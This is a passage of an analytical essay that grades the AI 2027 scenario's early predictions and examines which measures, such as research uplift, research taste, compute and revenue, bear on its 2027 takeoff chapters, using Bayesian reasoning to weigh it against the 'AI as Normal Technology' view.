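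Errors that cancel in an average of the scores sometimes cancel in reality too. When a forecast multiplies several quantities, overestimating one and underestimating another by the same factor leaves the answer unchanged. Errors in the same direction compound. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the February grading quoted Scott Alexander's retrospective on "bio anchors", Cotra's 2020 forecast of when there would be enough computing power for transformative AI. By Alexander's account, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the second a 243-fold gain. Smaller errors in the same direction made the forecast worse.

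A scorecard for that forecast would have shown two good scores and one bad one. The bad one decided the outcome.

### Counting verdicts

Another approach is to give each prediction a verdict and count the verdicts, which has the advantage of including events that have no number. One independent tracker, whose maintainer has no connection with the AI 2027 team, follows 53 predictions from the scenario. In 2026 they stood as follows:

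| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%. But nine of the 53 couldn't be tested yet, and it seems unfair to count them as failures. Leaving them out gives 27 of 44, or 61%. "Emerging" isn't a failure either, since it means there are early signs but not enough evidence for a firmer verdict. Leaving those out as well gives 27 of 31, or 87%. From the same list, a critic can say that only half of AI 2027's predictions are holding up, and a supporter can say that nearly nine in ten are.

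The 61% is probably the fairest of the three for judging what has happened so far, because it leaves out only the predictions that aren't due yet. Using the 87% means assuming that the emerging predictions will split in the same proportion as the others, which is doubtful because something that is clearly happening gets a verdict quickly, while something that isn't happening can stay "emerging" for a long time.

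The top of the table is also generous because it includes "on track" predictions, which haven't come true yet. A stricter count would include only the 14 confirmed ones, or 26% of the total. Predictions that came true early also had the wrong date.

The tracker's maintainer describes the 51% as broadly in line with the AI Futures Project's 65%, but the 51% is a share of predictions and the 65% is a pace relative to the scenario. If every event in the scenario arrived 10% late, the pace would be about 90% and the share that came true on time would be zero. More interestingly, the maintainer found that most capability predictions were behind, while many of those about safety, security and government were on time or early, a pattern that no single percentage can show.

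The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, gives half credit for unclear cases. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which the following edition marks as hits, partials or misses. A partial got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. The score is 48% counting only hits, and (33 + 6.5) / 69 ≈ 57% with half credit for partials.

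The 2025 predictions alone had two hits, five partials and three misses, which score 20% without half credit for partials and 45% with it. Half credit matters a lot when most results are partials, which is also when the grader's judgement matters most. The report's grades are its authors' own, and it advises readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion".

Counting the tracker's "emerging" predictions as partials, worth half a point each, would give (27 + 6.5) / 44 ≈ 76%. That is too generous, because an emerging prediction could still fail completely, whereas a partial in the State of AI Report is a final verdict on a prediction whose deadline has passed.

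The report sorts its older predictions into nine topics, with scores from 38% for geopolitics and investment to 75% for industry. The nine topic scores average 58%, almost the same as the 59% for all the predictions together, because the largest topic, research, has a score close to the overall average. Categories mattered a great deal in AI 2027's February grading because the largest category was probably well above average.

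Yes-or-no verdicts also handle timing badly. By its own account, the State of AI Report has missed more often on timing than on direction. Its 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. The 2019 edition marked this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. A pace-of-progress score would count that as slow progress rather than a wrong prediction. This is the main reason to prefer such a score for a scenario like AI 2027, where the order of events matters as well as their dates.

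### From a score to a date

The project turns its score into a date with one line of arithmetic, which the AI Futures Project gives in a footnote:

(2027 − 2025.25) × (1 / 0.75) + 2025.25 ≈ 2027.6

The first bracket is the 21 months from publication to January 2027. Dividing by a score of 0.75 gives 28 months, which puts the Automated Coder in about August 2027. The table shows the same calculation for other scores and for the end of 2027, when the story reaches superintelligence.

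| Pace | Source of the figure | January 2027 in the story becomes | End of 2027 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | Geometric mean of the five February scores | March 2029 | June 2031 |
| 0.58 | Lowest February category average | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 0.65 | February headline | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | August headline | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | February median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |
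| 0.90 | Top of the August range | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The project's range for August puts the arrival of the Automated Coder between March and October 2027. The latest date in the table is two years after the earliest. Part of that gap reflects real progress between February and August. But the four February rows describe the same events, and their dates range from May 2027 to March 2029 because of different choices about how to average the scores and which to include.

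The result also depends on the choice of milestone. In April, the AI Futures Project wrote that at 65% of the scenario's pace the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028, but the August formula gives December 2027 for the same pace. The dates most likely differ because the April estimate started from March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario. That is 23 months after publication, and 23 / 0.65 is about 35 months, or March 2028. An Automated Coder is slightly less capable, so it should come earlier, but the scenario doesn't give a date for it. If March 2027 is the right starting point, a pace of 0.75 gives late October 2027 instead of August.

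Dividing by a single number also assumes a constant pace. If the increase from 65% to 75% was entirely real, events had covered 9 × 0.65 ≈ 5.9 months of the story by the end of 2025, nine months after publication, and 15 × 0.75 ≈ 11.3 months by mid-2026. That is 5.4 months of the story in half a year, a pace of 0.9. At that pace, events would reach the story's January 2027 in late May 2027. But if half of the increase came from changes to the inputs, the pace in the first half of 2026 was only about 0.78, and the date moves to August 2027.

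The forum post *Checking in on AI-2027* measured progress as a delay instead, which it estimated in autumn 2025 at about one month. If the delay stayed at one month, events the story sets in January 2027 would happen in February. If it grew in proportion to the time elapsed, so that every five months of the story took six, they would happen in May. A single measurement can't distinguish the two cases, which is a good reason to grade the scenario more than once.

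None of these dates is slow by the AI Futures Project's standards, since its members' medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. Reaching the story's March 2027 milestone in mid-2028 would take a pace of 23 / 39 ≈ 0.59, and reaching it in mid-2030 would take 23 / 63 ≈ 0.37. A pace of 0.65 is faster than any of those medians implied, though many readers took it as a sign that AI 2027 had been too aggressive.

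In August, Kokotajlo was struck that the date from the 75% pace was close to those from three other methods, which extrapolate time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. He took the agreement between those three as some reason for more confidence. The 75% pace adds less evidence than it seems to, because it is itself an average that includes scores for uplift and revenue, and probably for time horizons. If staff surveys overstate uplift, for example, both the uplift extrapolation and the average will be too optimistic. Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have given the 75% pace much weight, since he moved his forecast for the Automated Coder only one month earlier to account for it.

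## Which early measures the 2027 chapters depend on

A wrong early prediction should count more if more of the later story depends on it. Most events in the 2027 chapters follow from a single loop in which AI automates coding and speeds up OpenBrain's research, the research produces a better model, and that model speeds up the research again, until the company has superintelligence. The loop needs computing power throughout. China's theft of Agent-2 and the decisions of officials and executives affect how the story ends, but they hardly change the speed of the loop before autumn 2027.

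### How the loop speeds up

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide this part of the story into milestones. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no extra chips. They then divide that time by the AI R&D progress multiplier, which rises as the AIs improve.

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone |
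|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, far better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

Suppose the multiplier rises by a constant proportion for each year of human-only work that gets done. If a gap takes H human-only years, the multiplier starts at m, and it grows by a factor of r on the way, then:

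time = (H / m) × (1 − 1/r) / ln(r)

The step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher takes (4 / 5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln(5), or about 0.40 years. The later steps take 0.30 and 0.16 years, so the three steps together take about ten months, compared with nine in the story. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which allows for much slower outcomes, gives a median of about a year.

Nearly all of this speed comes from the rise in the multiplier. If the multiplier stayed at 5x, the 118 human-only years in the table would take almost 24 years. An early measure therefore matters most to the 2027 chapters if it helps show when the loop starts or how fast the multiplier will rise afterwards. Nothing from 2025 or 2026 provides much evidence about the last step. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for that step's 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million.

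### Coding, computing power and taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland split AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Implementation means writing the code, running it and fixing it. Selection means deciding what to try and interpreting the results, which takes a skill called research taste.

They guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding about 100 times faster but research only about 5 times faster, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. They get to 5x by adding up the ways a company could reorganise its work around cheap code:

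- It could put all its chips on the most valuable project for a while, which now makes little sense because the chips sit idle while people write code (1.5x to 3x).
- It could run smaller experiments where possible (1.2x to 2x).
- It could waste less computing power on runs with bugs (1.2x to 2x).
- It could test more things in each experiment (1.1x to 1.5x).

They take a little off because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Together the guesses give 5.8x, which they round down.

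Without this reorganisation the gain would be much smaller. By the formula for labour uplift, coding 100 times faster makes researchers about 5 times as fast only if they spend 80% of their time coding. If they spend half their time coding, they are only twice as fast, which gives a multiplier of 1.26x with the labour share that Cunningham and colleagues used.

The late 2026 figures favour Kokotajlo and Lifland. METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies a multiplier of about 2.6x, and AI hasn't fully automated coding there. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't explain much of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks a larger supply of chips for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, some of the 2.6x comes from the extra chips. A lower multiplier would slow the start of the loop without stopping it. A multiplier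 of 2x instead of 5x at the superhuman coder stage would delay the superhuman researcher by about four months.

Computing power limits even a perfect workforce. If every researcher worked 30 times as fast, each would have a thirtieth as much computing power per hour's worth of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 0.6 times their current speed. They lowered this to 0.4 because frontier research uses more computing power, and then estimated 0.22 for a thirtieth of the computing power. That gives a speedup of 30 × 0.22, or about 7x. Extending the original 0.6 in the same way would have given about 14x, so their guess at how far to adjust a six-person survey changes the answer by a factor of two.

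The remaining multipliers leading to 25x are 3x for having 30 times as many researchers, 2.5x for making all of them as good as the best one, and roughly 0.5x for their lack of diversity.

The 2.5x comes partly from a survey of eight current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that research would go 6.25x faster if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. Better selection of experiments alone accounted for 3.25x. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually exceed the best humans at selection by a factor of at least 1,000, because they see no sign that returns fall off sharply at the top of the human range.

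The story from summer 2027 to its end therefore depends on research taste. Once coding is hardly a constraint and the chips are fully used, a company can only go faster by choosing better experiments. By contrast, METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) models taste and software engineering as one skill. It uses the model to estimate when AI will automate research, but not to predict how fast takeoff would be afterwards. Its author adds that takeoff could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

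### Evidence on research taste

AI 2027 makes no prediction about research taste for 2025 or 2026. In January 2027, Agent-2 has the taste of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. By March, Agent-3 codes better than anyone, but OpenBrain keeps its human engineers, partly because taste has proved hard to train. In June, the company's research would still slow by half without its people.

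The best measurement so far is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which gave AI models and human experts eight research problems, such as choosing the data to train a small language model on. Participants could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate AI, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *TasteVal* compared the models with the best expert attempt at each problem.

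The measure of taste was how much computing power an attempt saved compared with an expert's. If a model needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, versus every 14 months before that.

Taken at face value, this puts taste well ahead of the scenario, in which the leading company's AI still has below-average taste three months later. It may also mean that the scenario has AI gaining skills in the wrong order. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, which would eliminate the five months between those milestones. That now looks more likely than it did in 2025.

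There are good reasons not to take the result at face value, though:

- **Final results improved more slowly.** Jaffe and Sherburn also scored how good each final answer was, regardless of the computing power it took. That score has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are getting to expert-level answers much faster, but the answers themselves are not pulling away at the same rate.
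- **The problems were easy to check.** Every problem came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had not worked under that handicap, so the lower figure understates the model, and with four problems the drop could be chance.
- **Nobody had to choose a problem.** Deciding what is worth working on is part of taste, and perhaps the hardest part.

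The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied from run to run and then ignored any smaller improvements, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that didn't already exist in the literature. Most of the better ones combined published methods. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, and 72% of them were also combinations. The story depends on algorithmic breakthroughs, but those of March 2027 also develop known ideas. One lets a model reason in vectors instead of text, which Meta researchers had tried in 2024, and the other extends the way Google DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo. An AI that only combines and adapts published work might achieve both.

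The closest thing to a test of problem choice is TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest setting, which is only about two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. The answers are opinions, and nobody ran the proposed experiments, so a low score could partly mean that the experts were wrong. The result still suggests that models are weaker at choosing problems than at choosing experiments.

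The assumption about taste has a large effect on forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, using Kokotajlo's August settings for everything else. This raised from 51% to 88% the chance that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last, and it moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure improve as fast as the parts they did.

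They also put their result into Cunningham and colleagues' model of when AI progress could sustain itself. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research effort by about 15%. Cunningham's team estimated only about 9% from reported uplift, but they had left taste out. The TasteVal trend would make each chip used for experiments about 15% more productive per point. With that included, if AI directs all the research, progress sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham's team considers plausible for the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only for the higher values, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. Frontier companies probably spend more than that on experiments, so on these figures people would have to be almost entirely out of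 the process before progress could sustain itself. That fits the scenario, where the steepest acceleration comes after June 2027.

### Three ways of dating the Automated Coder

The loop starts in earnest when AI takes over coding, so the AI Futures Project has put most of its effort into forecasting when that will happen. Until the summer of 2026 it relied on METR's time horizons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added coding uplift and revenue. Each author sets their own weights for the three methods, and the team gives uplift the most weight.

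It prefers uplift because the level an Automated Coder would need is clearer for uplift than for time horizon or revenue. Uplift minus one also grows at a steadier rate as models improve. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift and reflect coding ability more directly than revenue does.

Kokotajlo's median estimates show how the uplift method works. In August 2026, he put coding uplift at 2x and the doubling time of uplift minus one at 5 months, and thought an Automated Coder would need 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

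log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time moves the date as follows.

| Estimate changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's staff surveys | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift already 4x, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 13 | September 2027 |
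| Uplift only 1.2x, the higher result of METR's second trial | 33 | May 2029 |
| 32x needed, the median in the project's full model | 25 | September 2028 |

The threshold matters least, which supports the team's reason for preferring uplift. The current value and growth rate matter much more, and they come from staff surveys and personal judgement.

A reader of the August update questioned whether uplift can date an Automated Coder at all. He argued that however much AI speeds up human programmers, that doesn't show it could work without them. Uplift does limit how much of the coding people can still be doing. If they have to do a share h of it at their old speed, uplift can't exceed 1/h, so 20x means that they do at most 5% of what they once did. But a company might be unable to do without that 5%. The AI Futures Project deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding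 task better than people, which is plausible, but the uplift data can't show it.

Time horizons and revenue give less certain dates. The best 80% time horizon was 3 hours in April 2026, and Kokotajlo had by then lowered his requirement to one year, or about 2,000 working hours. Going from 3 hours to 2,000 takes 9.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, the requirement is met in about May 2029. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it is met in May 2028. Researchers disagree strongly about which of these is more realistic, which is one reason the project relies less on time horizons.

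Revenue is hard to use to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive because it is unclear what level of revenue would correspond to one. Suppose the leading company's revenue keeps growing sixfold a year from $65 billion in September 2026. With an invented threshold of $500 billion a year, the Automated Coder arrives around November 2027, and with an equally invented threshold of $1 trillion, it arrives around March 2028.

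The ranking changed again within three months. In November, Lifland and colleagues switched milestones from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving became their biggest piece of evidence. They take it to mean that AI is making overall progress 1.7x as fast. Their August model, on Kokotajlo's settings, had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. All of them now think the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

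They also date it in simpler ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research work AI does gives late 2027. Extending the uplift that staff report gives mid-2028, though the team suspects that assuming steady exponential growth is too cautious. The August calculation of May 2028 for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, therefore already looks slow to the team. Research taste, once a setting in their model that mattered only after coding was automated, is now one of their main ways of dating the whole process.

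### Computing power and the wider economy

The 2027 chapters depend much more on how many chips the leading company has than on the size of its training runs. If it had far fewer chips than AI 2027 predicted, it would run fewer experiments. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjusted survey figure, halving a company's computing power slows its research by about a quarter, and the loss would be larger once coding was no longer a bottleneck. Companies came close to the story's predicted capabilities with far smaller models than it forecast. In the 2027 chapters, OpenBrain also chooses continuous further training over new giant runs.

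Whether AI spreads through the wider economy seems at first to matter even less. In the story, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 in-house, and the public gets a cheaper version only in July 2027, four months after AI automates coding. Until then, every step of the loop happens inside one company. OpenBrain could automate its own research even if hospitals and law firms hardly used AI. The AI Futures Project's model and METR's simpler one both leave out feedback from the economy, as METR notes.

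But the leading company needs money for chips. In Dean's forecast, it spends $40 billion on computing in 2026 and earns $45 billion, so its revenue roughly covers the cost. Investors could make up a shortfall for a while, as they have before, but they would want signs that revenue was coming. Revenue therefore matters more than adoption. A company that sells mostly to programmers can fund the loop just as well as one with customers across the whole economy.

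Adoption could also matter at the end of the loop. Tadepalli notes that METR's report concerns AI that automates AI research, while people who expect slow progress mostly doubt the next step, to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. These skeptics argue that AI companies will need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect. He finds this plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a side. If the skeptics are right, a company with customers in many industries would have an advantage, and the shallow adoption of 2026 would delay superintelligence without delaying the superhuman researcher. AI 2027 allows only four months for that step, so this could be a bigger error than any in the early chapters.

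Job losses affect the story through politics. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain, and the public sees AI as a plot by technology companies to take their jobs. The White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance but continues the race. Even the story's larger job losses don't slow the race by themselves, but because of them the public is already hostile when the Agent-4 leak comes in October. If job losses and public concern were as low as in 2026, the same leak might put less pressure on officials, and the government might not insist on a share of control.

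### China, theft and the two endings

China has not mobilised as the scenario predicted, but this barely changes the technical timeline, because DeepCent's chip supply doesn't affect OpenBrain's research speed. It matters for the argument about stopping Agent-4, which depends on DeepCent being only two months behind. DeepCent is that close because it has the stolen Agent-2 and nearly all of China's AI computing power. Even then, it progresses at half OpenBrain's speed, mainly for lack of chips. Without the national project, DeepCent would have far fewer chips and would probably be further behind, so OpenBrain could pause for longer without losing its lead.

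That doesn't make the race ending unlikely. The top US companies are closer together than in the story, so an American rival could play DeepCent's part. Executives and officials may also act on what they fear China is doing, since they often can't check. Theft also doesn't require a national project. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. That depends mostly on the company's security, which is one reason the missed SL3 prediction matters. What China could do with a stolen model would depend on its chips.

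Government choices can also affect the loop. The plan to give OpenBrain its American rivals' datacentres would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. In the slowdown ending, a similar transfer lets OpenBrain go back to weaker models without losing its lead.

The two endings follow the same technical events and differ because two committee members change their minds. No early measure of AI progress could predict that vote, but some might affect what the voters know. For example, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. She thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has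 already crossed it. A company that has to announce crossing such a threshold gives its government a warning that officials in the story get only from briefings and a leak.

### The measures compared

The table ranks the measures roughly by how much an error in each would change the 2027 chapters, with those that affect the loop above those that affect politics. Uplift and taste come first, and the data on both are weak. The data on spending and revenue are much better, but an error in them would change less. Scores are paces of progress unless otherwise noted.

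| Measure | Role in the later story | Current score | Quality of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift to AI research | Sets when the loop starts and how fast it first turns | About 1.3 | Poor: wide range, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| Research taste | Decides whether the climb to superintelligence takes months or years | No early prediction; best model 2.3x the best expert | Fair for choosing experiments, very poor for choosing problems |
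| 80% time horizon | Helps to date the Automated Coder | About 0.6 expected for December | Good until early 2026, imprecise since |
| Leading company's computing power | Limits how many experiments it can run | About 1.0 in 2025 | Fair: outside estimates |
| Revenue | Pays for chips; another way to date the Automated Coder | About 1.25 | Good |
| Datacentre spending | Supplies the chips for 2027 | About 1.5 | Good, but the totals include ordinary servers |
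| Size of training runs | Small | At most 0.3 for most Claude models | Poor: companies rarely publish it |
| Company security | Decides whether a theft succeeds | SL3 probably not reached | Poor: outsiders mostly learn of failures |
| China's mobilisation | Decides how close the race is, and so how costly a pause looks | Not visible by August 2026 | Fair for datacentres, poor for secret cooperation |
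| Jobs and adoption | Shape public anger; may matter for the last step to superintelligence | Right direction, smaller effect | Good for jobs, mixed for adoption |
| Public concern | Affects how much pressure a leak creates | Between 0.05 and 0.56 | Poor at such low levels |

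## How far a good early score supports the later chapters

If the chapters for 2025 and 2026 turn out to be mostly right, that will be good evidence for the 2027 chapters only if people who reject the 2027 chapters expected something different from those first two years. If everyone expected the same things, a correct prediction can't show who is right about 2027.

### How a correct prediction changes the odds

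Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. A reader's odds are the probability they give one view divided by the probability they give its rival. When a new fact arrives, the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each view made that fact:

new odds = old odds × P(fact, if the fast view is right) / P(fact, if the slow view is right)

All the probabilities in this example are invented. On the fast view, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence soon afterwards, as in AI 2027. On the slow view, AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did. A reader gives the fast view 20% and the slow view 80%, or odds of 1 to 4.

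Both views gave a 90% chance that AI agents would be unreliable in 2025. The agents were unreliable, but the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the reader stays at 20%.

Under the fast view, there was also a 60% chance that AI would double the speed of research at a leading company by late 2026, compared with 15% under the slow view. If that happens, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the odds become even, so the reader's probability for the fast view rises from 20% to 50%.

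Suppose four predictions come true, on revenue, valuation, datacentre spending and power. All four depend on an investment boom, which had a 60% chance under the fast view and a 15% chance under the slow view. Each prediction has a 90% chance of coming true in a boom and a 10% chance otherwise.

| Evidence | Probability on the fast view | Probability on the slow view | Ratio | Reader's new probability for the fast view |
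|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hit | 0.58 | 0.22 | 2.6 | 40% |
| Four hits, wrongly treated as independent | 0.113 | 0.0023 | 48 | 92% |
| Four hits, allowing for the shared cause | 0.394 | 0.0985 | 4.0 | 50% |

The last three hits together add only ten points. The first hit already makes a boom likely, and even certainty about a boom would give a ratio of only 4.

AI 2027's record has hits of all these kinds. Its prediction that agents would be unreliable in 2025 was an easy hit. Marcus's hostile 2025 critique, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, conceded that chapter and found each later one less plausible. He also expected systems like Agent-1 to stay in a "just a demo" phase for years, and his forecast differed from AI 2027's here. Claude Code's annualized revenue passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to AI Futures Project's April update. But Marcus also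 doubted that AI would be great at AI research by the end of 2025, and the project's own low estimate of uplift for that date suggests he was right.

### Where the rival views part

The best-known rival to AI 2027 is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that also came out in April 2025. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and its effects to be gradual. In July 2025 Kapoor and AI 2027's Thomas Larsen attended a two-day workshop to find near-term predictions on which the two camps strongly disagreed, and everyone involved was surprised when it failed to find any.

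The two teams then wrote a joint article, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which appeared in November 2025. They agreed that:

- AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- AI agents might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.
- AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans.

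A high score on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench can't settle the disagreement between AI 2027 and Narayanan and Kapoor, because they disagree about what such a score means. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a model can beat people on SWE-bench without being able to replace software engineers. AI 2027 also describes a gap between benchmarks and real work, but a smaller one, and it treats RE-Bench as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research.

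Steve Newman similarly wrote on Second Thoughts that the predictions of the "explosive" view and his own "it's-complicated" view "do not diverge" until strong AGI arrives. Eli Lifland objected that, taken literally, this would mean no evidence could separate the views before then, although Newman spent much of the post looking for such evidence. Lifland expected plenty of evidence before strong AGI, but he worried that people wouldn't change their views because there might be no obviously decisive piece of it. Newman agreed that he had overstated the point and changed the wording to "do not diverge much", adding that even this might not go far enough.

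If the views don't diverge at all, every likelihood ratio is 1 and no number of observations will change the reader's probability. If they diverge slightly, so that each observation has a ratio of 1.2, ten independent observations give a combined ratio of 6.2, which takes the reader in the example from 20% to 61%. However, it is hard to find ten observations that are independent.

The two views also shared some predictions that now look wrong. Both teams thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by October 2026 it had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Lifland also replied to a sceptical forum post, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which predicted that AI would produce no important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027 except by accident. He agreed with that and most of the post's other predictions as a median case,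 since AI 2027 was roughly his 80th percentile for speed. The mathematics results are a surprise for both camps. They probably count more against the slow view, but not by much, because Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI needs feedback from the real world, and a proof needs less of that than almost any other discovery.

The sceptic's post also predicted that AI wouldn't substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027. That prediction separates the views much better, and it already looks doubtful for the companies that build AI.

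### What would change each side's mind

In the joint article, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or will no longer be useful. They have also written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems.

These tests come too late to help judge AI 2027 now. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* describes an earlier one. According to the commenter, Narayanan said in an interview that he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. None seems to have done so, since agents were still unreliable outside easily checked work in the second half of 2026.

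The AI 2027 team sets no comparable test for itself in the article, but it makes claims that could fail. It thinks that within a decade strong AGI will more likely than not arrive and failures such as botched flight bookings will probably disappear. If agents still booked the wrong flights in 2035, that would count heavily against the team's view.

One reader of the Asterisk article proposed a case that could come up much sooner, in which AI does 60–70% of AI research tasks by 2027, including writing code and running experiments, but people still have to supply the new ideas. Would that still be normal technology? If people still did 30% of the work, researchers could be at most about 3.3 times as fast, and research as a whole would speed up by less.

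This gives a rough threshold, since a multiplier of 2x or even 3x is compatible with people remaining the bottleneck and the loop never taking off. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October converts to 2.6x, which is below the threshold, though the top of its range is above it. AI 2027 passes the threshold in March 2027, when Agent-3 speeds up algorithmic progress fourfold. Uplift is therefore the measure most likely to distinguish the views, but it may not do so before the spring.

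Forecasters can make such tests easier by publishing predictions for the steps along the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* criticises Anthropic for not doing this. It puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and describes what the years before would have to look like for Anthropic's prediction to be likely. AI 2027 does better, since almost every month has something to check. The joint article also mentions a collaboration on metrics to tell the two futures apart.

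### The two-stories objection

A reader of Second Thoughts argued that AI 2027 is "really two stories". In the first, things carry on more or less normally until early 2027. In the second, AI suddenly goes from doing well on benchmarks to taking over most office work. The reader saw no reason why the first story being right should imply the second, because people's jobs are full of tedious work that AI shows no sign of being able to do. He thought AI 2027 treats recursive self-improvement as a switch that magically solves such problems.

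The authors' own descriptions partly support him. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander summarises the scenario as gradually improving agents in 2025 and 2026, followed by an intelligence explosion in 2027. In a box at the end of the late 2026 chapter, AI Futures Project calls the forecast up to that point "substantially more grounded than what follows". For 2025 and 2026 the team mostly extended straight lines for computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 it bent those lines upwards to allow for AI speeding up AI research, and it calls these effects "inherently much less predictable". It allows a fivefold margin in either direction, so one year of the story could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

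Lifland's later estimates also span a wide range, which a revenue figure for 2026 does not narrow. He told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that his median time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, but his 80th percentile was about ten.

Bayes' rule shows why. The earlier example had only two views, but many people accept something like AI 2027's account of 2026 and expect a slow climb afterwards. Forecasts can fall between AI 2027's and those of Narayanan and Kapoor, although their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two worldviews. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader gives 20% to AI 2027, 40% to fast progress followed by a slow takeoff, and 40% to the normal-technology view. Suppose also that fast progress in 2026 has a 60% probability under each of the first two views and 15% under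 the third.

| View | Before | After fast progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 20% | 29% |
| Fast progress, slow takeoff | 40% | 57% |
| Normal technology | 40% | 14% |

The hit makes the normal-technology view much less likely, but most of the probability that view loses goes to the slow takeoff. AI 2027 still ends up with a probability below one in three.

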